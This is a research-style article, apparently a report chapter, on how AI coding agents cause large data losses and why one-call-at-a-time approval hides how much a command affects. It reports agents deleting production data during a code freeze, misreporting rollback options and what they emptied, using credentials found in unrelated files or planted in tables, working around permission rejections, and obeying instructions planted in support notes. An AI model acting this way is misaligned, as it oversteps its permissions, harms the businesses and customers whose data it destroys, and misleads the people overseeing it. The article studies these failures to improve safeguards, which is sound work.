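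The reset affected all 22 tables, deleting almost 130 listings of software tools, 21 comparison configurations, and the site's users, reviews and likes. Two tables disappeared entirely because the old migrations did not include them. The agent stopped within minutes, told the developer that the database was gone, and took the blame. The developer recovered much of the content from backups and other sources. Antipov's account is based on the developer's Reddit post, but Prisma's documentation warns about the same mechanism.

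An approver would have had trouble spotting the danger in this call, because the word `diff` suggests a command that only reads, and the danger depended entirely on the address passed to `--shadow-database-url`.

The best-known deletion of this kind happened in July 2025, when an agent from the AI coding platform Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr. Fortune reported that the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, and that Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. The agent later said it had "panicked" when queries came back empty, but a model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

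The agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that a rollback would not work. *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu, 2026) says the platform's rollback restored the data, while Fortune says Lemkin recovered it manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases, better rollback, and a mode in which the agent can only plan. Of these, the separation deals most directly with hidden scale, because a mistaken command then runs against test data.

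### The same mistakes on different databases

Kaya and colleagues place the Replit deletion at the level of deployment tools. Their experiments study the level below, where statements go straight to the database engine. They registered their hypotheses in October 2026, before the main runs, and built an imaginary online shop with production and staging (test) data. One production row in fifty was a protected record. The main outcome was permanent loss, meaning that a mistake deleted or altered protected rows beyond what the task required and the engine's own recovery features could not restore them.

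The authors develop LibreDB Studio, an open-source database tool, and their team also sells a commercial product. They disclose this and have published their code and records, but no independent group has repeated the work.

In the first part of the study, a script, not a model, applied 22 typical mistakes to PostgreSQL, MySQL, MariaDB and SQLite. Four were mass deletes and two were mass updates without a filter. With default settings and no backup, each of these six caused permanent data loss on all four engines.

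Dropping a table inside a transaction and then rolling back was the only one of the 21 mistakes applicable to at least two engines that had different results between engines. PostgreSQL and SQLite restored the table. MySQL and MariaDB did not, because they commit the open transaction before they drop a table. The vendors' minimum backup setup reversed every loss of protected rows, although the script took the backup under ideal conditions, with no legitimate changes between the backup and the mistake.

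Kaya and colleagues then tested two defences. One was least privilege, which gives a database account only the permissions an application needs. The account could read, insert, update and delete rows but not drop or truncate tables. The other was a denylist, a set of text patterns that blocks dangerous statements before they reach the database. The table shows how many harmful cases each defence stopped, excluding SQLite, which has no user accounts.

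| Mistake | Cases | Stopped by least privilege | Stopped by the strong denylist | Stopped by both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass delete | 12 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Mass update | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Dropping a table or similar object | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Running a staging clean-up on production | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Phrasing designed to evade the denylist | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Least privilege stopped none of the mass updates because permissions limit the kinds of statements an account can run, not the number of rows they change. An account that may update one order may update all of them. The denylist stopped every mass update, but this is less impressive than it looks because the same people wrote its rule against `UPDATE` without `WHERE` and the mistakes that violate it, in the same week. A simpler keyword denylist stopped none of the mass updates and three of the mass deletes.

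Half of the mass deletes got through even with both defences in place. A text pattern can detect a missing filter, but it can't determine how many rows a filter matches.

### What agents did on nine databases

In the second part, six small open-weight models with 4 to 35 billion parameters worked on tasks with hidden hazards. The models ran on a single laptop, and the 9,468 trials covered nine engines: PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite, ClickHouse, Cassandra, MongoDB, Valkey, Kafka and OpenSearch. Kaya and colleagues tested no frontier models or commercial coding agents, so the failure rates are a poor guide to what today's leading systems would do. However, a given statement has the same effects on a given engine whichever model wrote it.

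One task, T09, directly tests which rows an update changes. Prices have risen for Turkish customers, and the agent must add 10% to the totals of their production orders. With default permissions, 12 of 324 trials (3.7%) caused permanent loss: five on SQLite, four on ClickHouse, two on Kafka and one on OpenSearch. In one of the ClickHouse cases, the agent had only renamed the orders table, and every row was intact.

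PostgreSQL and MySQL had no such losses in 36 trials each. MariaDB, which is closely related to MySQL, had losses in about one in nine trials of a secondary run, so differences between engines on a single task probably mean little.

The protected rows also reveal large errors more reliably than small ones. If an update wrongly changes m random rows, the chance that it misses every protected row is about 0.98ᵐ, or 82% for 10 rows, 13% for 100 and 0.2% for 300. The measure would almost certainly catch a forgotten country filter, but it could easily miss a filter that matches a few rows too many. In another task, where agents had to repair a failing revenue report, they deleted production orders without touching a protected row in 19 of 612 trials.

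Across the 12 core tasks with default permissions, the share of trials with permanent data loss ranged from zero on Cassandra (0 of 432) to about 15% on MySQL and SQLite. The table gives the number of trials with permanent loss, out of 432 in almost every case. The last two columns exclude trials that lost only a backup copy of the orders table.

| Engine | Any loss, default permissions | Any loss, least privilege | Original rows, default permissions | Original rows, least privilege |
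|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| ClickHouse | 17 | 16 | 17 | 15 |
| MongoDB | 30 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| OpenSearch | 47 | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Kafka | 49 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| Valkey | 57 | 1 | 48 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 59 | 22 | 21 | 21 |
| MySQL | 66 | 30 | 31 | 29 |
| SQLite | 67 | not applicable | 27 | not applicable |

With default permissions, 215 of the 392 losses affected only the backup copy. Most of these came from a task in which the user lists the tables the application needs and asks the agent to remove everything else. The list leaves out the backup, so an agent that drops it is following instructions. Kaya and colleagues added the count of original rows after seeing their first results, so it is exploratory, but it is a better measure of how much live data the agents destroyed.

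Permanent loss depended about as much on the model as on the engine. With default permissions, it ranged from 3.0% for Granite-4.1-8B to 16.8% for Gemma-4-12B. For original rows, the range was 1.5% to 8.1%. A registered hypothesis was that attempted damage would vary more between engines than between models. The data met the test, but the measure of damage included deletions and updates that users had requested. A recount that used only the tasks with hazards and corrected for missed updates was inconclusive.

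Small gaps between engines are unreliable too. The three repeats of each task usually ended the same way, so the 432 trials contain far fewer independent observations. Allowing for this, the plausible range for MySQL is 7% to 25%. MySQL also logs changes by default, and an operator might have rebuilt the data from that log, but the experimental setup cleared it before each trial.

Cassandra's zero comes from its default of saving a snapshot before it truncates or drops a table, the two commands the agents mostly used. It saves nothing before an ordinary `UPDATE` or `DELETE` of rows, and the only permanent loss on Cassandra came from an `UPDATE`. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes by default but has no undo for deleted rows. On both engines, an operator can recover a dropped table more easily than rows that a bad filter changed or deleted.

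On Valkey, which stores data under keys, most losses came from commands that have no filter. `FLUSHDB` empties whichever numbered database the connection is using. Production data was in database 0, where every connection starts, and staging data was in database 1. In 23 trials, an agent that meant to clear staging ran `FLUSHDB` without first switching to database 1 and emptied production. Another 15 losses in the staging tasks involved `FLUSHALL`, which empties every database.

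With default permissions, the models completed only about a quarter of ordinary tasks in Valkey. They still did a lot of damage, because emptying a database takes a one-word command and, unlike changing the right record, requires no knowledge of the data.

### What restricted permissions changed

Least privilege reduced permanent loss on six of the eight engines where it applied. Much of that reduction came from protecting the backup copy. It eliminated losses of original rows on Valkey and Kafka, where it withheld the commands that caused nearly all of them, but it made almost no difference to those losses on PostgreSQL, MySQL, OpenSearch and ClickHouse, because the account could still delete or change rows.

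Some agents also worked around the database's rejections. In one task, the user says the disk is 95% full and asks the agent to free space. After the database rejected a `TRUNCATE` or `DROP TABLE`, the agent deleted rows from the same table with `DELETE` in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL. A `DELETE` without a filter empties a table, just as `TRUNCATE` does. Kaya and colleagues made this count after the main analysis, too.

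Planted instructions caused between a third and a little over half of the original-row losses on the four SQL engines (PostgreSQL, MySQL, SQLite and ClickHouse). In these trials, the user asks for a summary of recent support notes, and one note contains an instruction to delete every cancelled order first. Agents that read the note obeyed it 35% to 48% of the time, and in one SQLite trial this removed 1,636 orders. The filter in such a statement is accurate, so an approver who looked only for missing or overly broad conditions would find nothing wrong.

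The Replit deletion happened during a code freeze, and one of the tasks also includes a freeze. The agents changed nothing in any of that task's 612 trials, but the user wants only a count of cancelled orders, so the agents had little reason to write to the database.

A restricted account also offers little protection if the agent can find the login for a more powerful one. Kaya and colleagues planted an administrator's password in one of the application's tables. Agents saw it in 106 of the 4,032 main trials with restricted permissions and used it in 24. Eighteen of those uses were for a structural change that the user had requested but the agent's own account could not make. Two of the uses led to permanent loss.

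Users could not always learn the extent of the damage from the agent. Of 739 trials that caused damage, at least 20% ended without a usable account of it, mostly because the agent ran out of turns before reporting. On Valkey, several agents reported that they had cleared database 1, which held the staging data, when they had emptied production.

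## Scripts that repeat a call, and single calls that delete a whole container

A database finds all the rows that match a `DELETE` statement, but many online services have an API (an interface for programs) that handles only one object per request. Deleting 40 customers' payment cards then takes 40 requests. An agent that needs to change many objects writes a script that fetches a list and sends a request for each entry. The approver sees only the one tool call that runs the script, however many entries the script changes.

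Suppose Ana's shop keeps its customer accounts with such a service. Of its 3,000 accounts, 40 are closed, and Ana asks an agent to delete the payment card saved in each closed account. The agent writes this Python script:

```python
closed = []
page = 1
while True:
    batch = api.get("/accounts", status="closed", page=page)
    if not batch:
        break
    closed.extend(batch)
    page += 1
for account in closed:
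    api.delete(f"/accounts/{account['id']}/card")
```

The service returns accounts in pages of 20. The `while` loop requests one page after another until a page comes back empty, which takes three requests. The last two lines then send 40 deletions. The number 40 appears nowhere in the script, and the script would run unchanged on a list of 40,000 accounts.

### How small changes alter the total

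If the agent writes `state="closed"` when the parameter is called `status`, some services return an error, but many others ignore the unknown parameter and return every account. The script then deletes 3,000 cards without reporting a problem.

A second loop inside the first multiplies the total. If Ana wants the order records of closed accounts removed, the agent can replace the last line with these two:

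```python
    for record in api.get(f"/accounts/{account['id']}/records"):
        api.delete(f"/records/{record['id']}")
```

With 250 records in each account, the script now makes 40 × 250 = 10,000 deletions. If the accounts differ in size, the total is m₁ + m₂ + … + mₖ, where mᵢ is the number of records in account i, so one very large account can add more deletions than all the others combined.

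| Version of the script | Accounts in the list | Deletions per account | Total deletions |
|---|---|---|---|
| As intended | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Misspelt filter | 3,000 | 1 | 3,000 |
| Nested loop | 40 | 250 | 10,000 |
| Misspelt filter and nested loop | 3,000 | 250 | 750,000 |

Paging can also make the total too low. Suppose the script deletes the closed accounts themselves page by page, without collecting the full list first. Once the first 20 accounts are gone, the other 20 move up to page 1. The script asks for page 2, finds it empty and stops with half the accounts still there. A developer who sees 20 deletions may conclude that there were only 20 closed accounts.

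Retries matter when a response gets lost on the network, because the script can't tell whether the service acted on the request. Repeating the deletion of a particular record is harmless, since the record has already gone. Repeating a refund pays the customer twice. Suppose the service carries out every request, each response goes missing with probability p, and the script retries up to r times. The average number of refunds per customer is then

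1 + p + p² + … + pʳ

With p at 2% and three retries, 10,000 customers receive about 10,204 refunds. If a fault blocks every response, they receive 40,000. The usual remedy is an idempotency key, a unique code that the script attaches to each refund and sends again with any retry, so the service can recognise the duplicate.

### Code as the agent's action

An agent would need 43 ordinary tool calls to do what Ana's first script does in one. In 2024 Xingyao Wang and colleagues proposed CodeAct, a design in which an agent acts by writing and running code. CodeAct inspired Code Mode, a similar design from the network and cloud services company Cloudflare, according to Cloudflare's *Codemode* documentation.

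*Code Mode* (Varda and Pai, September 2025) introduced Cloudflare's design. The agent gets a single tool, which runs code, and its other tools become functions that the code can call. Varda and Pai argue that models write code better than they call tools, because the models' training data contains a vast amount of real code and only a small, contrived set of tool calls. They report that agents handle more tools, and more complex ones, this way, but give no measurements.

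Cloudflare has since applied the design to its own API. Carey's *Code Mode* describes the code as a "compact plan" that can combine several operations. InfoQ (2026) reports that the agent sees two tools, `search()` and `execute()`, instead of one for each operation. A permission rule based on the tool's name can't separate lookups from deletions, because both run through `execute()`.

Anthropic's programmatic tool calling, which the earlier example of 20 employees' budgets used, dates from the same period. The public beta's version label is dated 20 November 2025, according to LiteLLM's *Anthropic Programmatic Tool Calling*. Anthropic now recommends the feature for operations across many items, such as checking 50 endpoints.

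### Whether anyone approves the inner calls

When an agent runs an ordinary script through the shell, the approver decides once. The script then sends its requests directly to the service, and the harness receives only what the script prints.

Programmatic tool calling gives the developer more control. Each time the code calls one of the developer's tools, Anthropic pauses the code and sends the call, with its arguments, to the developer's application. The application runs the tool and returns the result, and the code resumes. A field in the message shows that the call came from code. The application could therefore send every such call to an approver before running it, but the developer has to build that step. Anthropic says the feature is a weak fit for tools that need immediate user feedback between calls.

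Waiting for a person's approval can also cause the same change to be made twice. The running code waits about four minutes for a result before it raises a timeout error, and Claude typically retries the call. If the user returns after five minutes and approves both requests, the application may make the change twice unless it checks for duplicates. If the user refuses, the application can respond only with a tool result, which the code may treat as an ordinary error. A loop that skips errors will then move on to the next account.

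Some libraries for building agents supply the approval step. With AI SDK's *Tool Approvals*, tools run automatically by default, but a developer can require approval for selected ones. These rules don't apply to tools that run on the model provider's servers. Anthropic's code runs on Anthropic's servers, so the rules could presumably cover the inner calls but not the code block that makes them.

In an earlier documented version of Cloudflare's Code Mode, code could not use any tool that required approval, but it could call all the others without pausing. The current version, explained in Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, can pause at individual calls. A developer marks certain methods as requiring approval. When the code reaches one, the runtime records the proposed action and stops the code, and the application can show the user the method and its arguments. If the user approves, the runtime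 runs the same code again from the top, using the recorded results of earlier calls instead of repeating them. It then carries out the approved action and continues to the next pause.

If the developer had marked card deletion this way, Ana's script would pause 40 times. If she realised at the 21st pause that the list was wrong and refused, the run would end, but the first 20 cards would stay deleted. Undoing them requires a separate rollback, which works backwards through the log and reverses only the methods the developer wrote a reversal for. Cloudflare marks a run as rolled back once at least one call has been reversed, so a run could be marked that way with 19 of the 20 cards still missing.

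### Deleting the container

The nested loop sends 10,000 requests to delete 10,000 records. If the service deletes an account's records along with the account, 40 requests delete the same records. If all the accounts belong to one project, a single request can delete everything.

| What the agent deletes | Deletion requests | Records lost |
|---|---|---|
| Each record in the closed accounts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
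| The closed accounts | 40 | 10,000 |
| The project that holds all 3,000 accounts | 1 | 750,000 |

Cloud providers group resources in several such containers. A volume is a virtual disk, which may hold an entire database. A project groups the servers, databases and settings of one application. An infrastructure stack is a set of resources that one tool creates and manages together. Deleting any of these normally deletes its contents. A limit on how often an agent may delete resources would interrupt the 10,000 requests but allow the single request.

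Counted in volumes, the next case has an affected count of 1.

### One request at PocketOS

PocketOS makes software that car rental businesses use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

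The agent was working in the company's staging environment when it ran into a mismatch between credentials. It tried to solve the problem by deleting a volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. To do so it used an API token, a string of characters that serves as a password for programs, which it had found in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, and Crane had not known that it could also delete volumes. The agent then sent Railway this instruction:

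`mutation { volumeDelete(volumeId: "3d2c42fb-...") }`

The volume held the production database. The deletion took nine seconds, and Railway's API required no confirmation. An approver reading the request could have seen that it would delete a volume, but not whether the volume belonged to staging or production, or how much data it held. The agent later wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging. If so, rereading the request would not have corrected the guess.

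According to Crane, the volume's backups disappeared too, because Railway kept them on the same volume. The newest backup PocketOS could use was three months old. On Saturday, customers arrived to collect cars from businesses that no longer had any record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping to rebuild bookings from payment histories, calendars and emails.

Railway's account differs from Crane's in two respects. Crane wrote that every Railway token has full access. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed and that this one had account-wide access, though he concedes that the token creation process didn't make the choice obvious. He also writes that the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate off-site copies for disasters. The data did survive, and Crane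 announced on 27 April that Railway had recovered it, in a post quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). But a customer could not have relied on copies that the dashboard didn't show.

Railway already delayed deletions made through its dashboard by 48 hours, but not those made through the API. Another user had discovered the difference eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a thread on Railway's forum about a volume deleted on 13 April, an employee explained that API deletions were immediate and permanent. After the PocketOS case, Railway extended the delay to API deletions.

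The delay can confuse a caller who expects the volume to vanish. In *Detached volumes can't be deleted*, meirelon describes seeing deleted volumes still listed, concluding that the deletions had failed, and repeating them. An agent that checks its work by listing the volumes could draw the same conclusion and look for a more forceful method.

### One command at DataTalks.Club

DataTalks.Club, which runs online courses in data engineering, managed its servers with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from a written description and records them in a *state file*. The command `terraform destroy` deletes every resource in that file without having to name any of them, so what it deletes depends on which state file is in place.

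On the evening of 26 February 2026, the founder, Grigorev, was using Claude Code to move another website to the cloud provider AWS. He recounts in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More* that Claude had advised a separate setup for the new site, but he put both sites in the same setup to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

Grigorev had also changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Without it, Terraform had no record of the existing system and began to build everything again. He noticed the long list of new resources and stopped the command, but it had already created some duplicates. He asked Claude to find and delete only the duplicates. While Claude worked, he copied the old Terraform folder to the new computer and pointed Claude to it for comparison.

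Claude unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one. It then proposed `terraform destroy`, reasoning that Terraform had created the duplicates and could remove them more cleanly. Grigorev found this logical and let it run. The command would have targeted that evening's duplicates if the new state file had still been in place. Because Claude had replaced it, the command deleted the production database, the private network, the server cluster and the load balancers. The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries, and its automated snapshots were also deleted.

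Fortune (2026) traced the loss to a small setup mistake on the new laptop. The missing file started the trouble, but by itself it led only to duplicates. The production system was in danger only once the old file came back. Terraform can list planned deletions and wait for confirmation, but this command ran with automatic approval. Rootly's interview with Grigorev, *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, also lists among the causes a mode that skips Claude Code's permission prompts.

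AWS support found a snapshot that did not appear in Grigorev's console and restored the database about 24 hours after the deletion. One table contained 1,943,200 rows. Kaya and colleagues observe that at both PocketOS and DataTalks.Club, the data survived in a layer the agent could not reach.

Grigorev blamed himself for relying too much on the agent and on backups he had never fully tested. He has since added backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and each night a program restores a copy of the database and checks that it works. He turned on deletion protection in both Terraform and AWS, and moved the state file to shared storage so it no longer depends on one laptop. Claude may still help prepare a Terraform plan, but Grigorev reviews it and runs the commands himself.

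### Two outages caused by people

Atlassian, which makes the work-tracking software Jira, had a similar failure in April 2022 with no agent involved. Its script ran a loop, and each request in the loop could delete a container. Atlassian (2022) reviewed the failure at length.

The company wanted to remove an outdated app from customers' sites, where a site holds all of a customer's Atlassian products. The team requesting the deletion gave the team running it the identifiers of whole sites instead of those of the app. The API accepted either kind of identifier and deleted whatever it referred to, without a warning. Between 07:38 and 08:01 UTC on 5 April, the script deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers.

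Several checks before this run missed the error. Colleagues reviewed which part of the API the script called and how, but not the identifiers. Testing in the staging environment could not expose the error because the identifiers did not exist there. A first production run on 30 sites went perfectly because its list predated the misunderstanding and contained the correct app identifiers. Counting the entries in the list would probably not have raised an alarm either, since the team expected to remove the app from many sites. The loop made the expected kind of request once per site, but each request deleted far more than intended.

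A loop over an API is slower than the file deletions described earlier, but it can still finish before anyone intervenes. Atlassian's script deleted about 38 sites a minute. A customer opened the first support ticket after eight minutes, when roughly 300 sites had gone if the pace was steady. Atlassian's monitoring didn't flag the deletions because they went through a standard process, and the company declared a major incident 16 minutes after the script had finished.

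Atlassian took up to 14 days to restore the sites, although it reported that no customer ultimately lost more than five minutes of data. It could restore a single site, but it had no automated way to restore hundreds at once. Its first method took about 70 steps and 48 hours for each batch. The script had also deleted customers' contact details and site addresses, which many of them needed to file a support request.

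Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites. It committed to "soft deletes", which keep data recoverable for a period, and to testing every new deletion process on its own sites before extending it to customers in stages. In August 2022, it reported that fewer internal services could now delete sites. In November 2022, it announced that it was also developing a control that would suspend a site for 14 days before deleting it, so that the customer's administrators could ask for it back.

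A single command caused an outage at Amazon's S3 storage service on 28 February 2017. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption* (2017), an employee following an established procedure meant to remove a few servers from a subsystem used for billing, but one of the command's inputs was wrong and it removed a larger set. Those servers supported two other subsystems, one that tracked where every stored object was and one that allocated space for new ones. Both needed a full restart, which took longer than expected because AWS had not fully restarted them in its larger regions for many years. S3 in the affected region took more than four hours to return to normal, and other AWS services that depended on it also failed.

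AWS judged that the tool had allowed too much capacity to be removed too quickly. It changed the tool to remove servers more slowly and to refuse any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum capacity. The capacity check uses the current state of the servers as well as the command, so it can stop a mistyped input that looks valid. AWS also began auditing its other operational tools for similar checks.

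## Why approving calls one at a time does not reveal the number

Most people who approve a coding agent's tool calls see little besides the command, unlike the capacity check that AWS added after its outage. Four separate causes hide the number of affected objects from them. The approval prompt shows the command's text, but the number depends on data and on other code that the command runs. An agent can write a script in one call and run it in another. Harnesses request one approval per call, however many objects the call changes. And people who answer many approval prompts stop reading them closely.

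### Commands that run other code

*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to remove a project's build files and recompile the project. The agent proposes `make clean && make`. The approver sees the same text in every workspace, but what it deletes depends on the Makefile, a file that lists commands under short names such as `clean`. In one workspace, the commands under `clean` delete `build/`, and the second `make` regenerates it. In another, they delete `src/`, which holds the source code, and `.git/`, which holds the project's history.

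The number of files deleted would not by itself distinguish the two cases. A young project's source and history may contain fewer files than its build directory, so the destructive run can delete fewer files. The approver needs to know both which files the command will delete and how many, and the command shows neither.

Zhong and colleagues describe a similar prompt for `python3 setup.py`. It looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the file contains. To find out how much such a command will affect, a reviewer has to read the file and every script it calls, directly or indirectly, and check the value of each variable.

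People seldom describe doing that. For *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 31.8% said they check the file that a request names, and 25.2% said they focus on the command or title. Most also said they take more care over dangerous requests, with 76.6% looking more closely at writes, deletions and requests for higher privileges, and 69.2% less willing to let an agent delete files. That caution depends on recognising a deletion, and the command `python3 setup.py` doesn't show whether the script deletes anything.

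The length of a command doesn't show how much it will change either. Zhong and colleagues reproduce a Codex prompt in which the user has to read a small program to approve replacing one word on a single line of one file. The command checks that the file exists, prints an error and stops if it doesn't, replaces the word, and then searches for both the old and the new word.

### What an approver can calculate in advance

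An approver has no general method for calculating the count for arbitrary code. Suppose a checker could take any script, together with the full state of the machine, and return the number of files the script will delete. For a script that runs some program P, which deletes nothing, and then deletes `a.txt`, the correct answer is 1 if P finishes and 0 if P runs forever. The checker could therefore be used to determine whether any such program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program.

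The proof rules out only a checker that is right about every script. A checker can still handle many scripts and return "unknown" for the rest. A harness can also stop commands after a time limit, so that no script runs forever. Even then, the only method that works for all code is to run it up to the limit on a copy of the system and see what changed. The number of files the user's account may delete is always an upper bound, but it is the same for `make clean` in both workspaces.

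Many commands are much simpler than arbitrary code:

| Command | What determines the count | How to find it without running the command |
|---|---|---|
| An Edit call on one file | The call, up to a limit of 1 | Read the call |
| `rm a.txt b.txt c.txt` | The call, up to a limit of 3 | Read the call |
| `rm *.txt` | The call and the directory | List the matching files |
| `DELETE FROM orders WHERE status = 'cancelled'` | The call and the database | Test the filter on each row |
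| `make clean` | The call, the Makefile and every program it starts | No method works in general |

The SQL statement in the table has no loops and calls no other code. If Ana's shop has 10,000 orders, the database can count the matching rows with at most 10,000 comparisons, and every comparison finishes. Cascading deletions require more lookups, but the links are in the table definitions, so the total is still computable. The general problem returns if a database table has a trigger, a procedure the database runs automatically when rows change, because a trigger can contain code of its own.

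An approver with access to the orders table can therefore find out how many orders the statement would delete if it ran at that moment. But a permission prompt normally contains only the statement.

### Scripts written in one call and run in another

When Ana asked for the payment cards of closed accounts to go, the agent wrote a Python script with a loop. In many harnesses this takes two tool calls, one to save the script and one to run it:

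| Tool call | What the approver sees | Affected count |
|---|---|---|
| Write `cleanup.py` | The whole script | 1 file |
| `python3 cleanup.py` | A file name | 40 cards, or 3,000 if the script misspells a parameter |

The call that contains the deletion code looks like ordinary editing and deletes nothing. The call that deletes the cards contains no deletion code.

Beno (2026), in *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents*, shows how a detailed set of rules handles such calls. Beno develops a commercial policy engine that checks each tool call against a list of rules, and tested 22 "decision models" for it. These models return a probability for each question instead of writing text. The rule on permanent deletion covers `rm`, SQL deletions and many other commands. Its exceptions include writing a script or migration file without running it, even if the file contains `rm` or `DROP`.

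The exception is sensible on its own. Writing a script deletes nothing, and a developer may want to read or test it before anyone runs it, so refusing the write would often be a false block. But in Beno's main setting, the model sees one call at a time, with a few details such as the working directory and the type of shell. When the agent later runs `python3 cleanup.py`, that call does not contain the text that would match the rule.

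Beno marks a label as unknown when the call has too little evidence to decide whether a rule applies, and leaves those labels out of the scores. Seven models detected more than 98% of hazards once the rules included examples and counterexamples. These results cover only hazards visible in the call, in a synthetic set of calls that other models wrote and labelled.

Even when the deletion rule matches, it doesn't show how much will be deleted. It covers SQL deletions with or without a `WHERE` clause and `rm` on any target, including folders that a tool can regenerate. The score is the probability that the action permanently deletes something, so deleting one row and emptying the table can score the same.

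Long scripts are a problem even in the call that writes them if the approver reads only the beginning. When Beno cut actions longer than 16 KiB (about 16,000 characters) down to that length, detection fell by 9 to 39 percentage points for 19 of 21 models. The test included only 20 such actions, so the size of the drop is uncertain. But ten models all fell from 100% to exactly 65.2%, which suggests that the missing text caused the drop and that a better model would not have helped.

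A person who approves both calls can connect them if they read the script closely the first time and remember it when the agent runs it, perhaps twenty prompts later. In some tools, the user never reviews the script. According to Zhong and colleagues, Codex, OpenCode and Cursor let an agent write files anywhere in the project without asking.

### One question for 5,000 deletions

Suppose an agent has to delete 5,000 old export files, and its harness offers a tool that deletes one file per call and asks the user to approve each call. At five seconds per approval, the user would spend almost seven hours approving them all. If the agent runs `rm exports/*.csv` in the shell instead, the user needs only one five-second approval to delete the same files.

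Before auto mode, Claude Code asked by default for approval of every file write and every shell command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Each call produced one prompt, however many items it affected. Because the largest operations tend to need the fewest calls, a user who judged how much the agent was doing by the number of prompts would have tended to mistake large operations for small ones.

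Packing more into each call also means fewer interruptions for the user. With only the shell, Fan and colleagues' largest model made between a quarter and a third fewer calls, so a harness that required approval for each call would have produced that many fewer approval requests for roughly the same amount of work. The models also used the shell often when they had a choice. With the full set of tools, Mistral-Medium-3.5 used it for 72% of its actions on command-line jobs and 40% of those on software issues.

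A harness runs its built-in tools itself, so it can check each file's path before acting. It doesn't run the steps inside a shell command, and the rules for its built-in tools don't apply there. Zhong and colleagues count 77 reports in which this difference contributed to the harm.

Users often reduce the number of questions further, so one answer can cover many calls, each of which can cover many files. The Codex prompt for replacing one word offered to stop asking about that kind of command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 62% of users had chosen such an option for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began in that mode. About half of active command-line users had written their own rule to let some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any Python or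 JavaScript program, which Anthropic considers nearly the same as allowing everything.

### Reviewers who approve almost everything

Users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. By August 2026 the company put the figure at 97%.

Most of an agent's commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents and only 3% of its permission requests. These rates are only loosely comparable, since people may reject a plan because they prefer a different design, while a request to run the tests gives them little to disagree with.

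An experiment that Anthropic commissioned gives better evidence. An outside company recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did nothing. Anthropic then ran auto mode's classifier on the same commands. The testers blocked 143 of them (13.6%) and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The rest of the table follows by subtraction:

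| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If every command had needed approval from both the testers and the classifier, they would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier did alone. The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

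The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer at work, because they were not using their own code. They also knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what. A developer whose production database was at risk might do better than 13.6%. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the figures to explain why it was making auto mode the default.

The experiment tested whether people were paying attention, not whether they could work out how much a command would affect. Most testers let the danger pass even though it was plain in the text. With a command like `make clean`, even a tester who read every word would have found nothing to object to.

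Developers' own reports are consistent with this. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Sixty-four percent said they often approve at least one of seven types of action without close review. These types included running destructive or privileged commands and changing production or database settings.

Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, against 67% of other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. The share was higher among developers aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those aware of none (43%). This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more problems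 and approve more requests.

Developers who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more requests without a close look, so large tasks may receive the least scrutiny. People who inspect diffs, which are line-by-line comparisons of old and new text, were less likely to approve destructive commands without checking them closely. A diff gives a reviewer something definite to check, but a shell command produces no diff until it has run.

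In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee said there was no way to go through all the requests. Both surveys relied on volunteers describing their own behaviour, so actual attention may well be lower. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. People had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the user wanted.

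### The causes in 290 public reports

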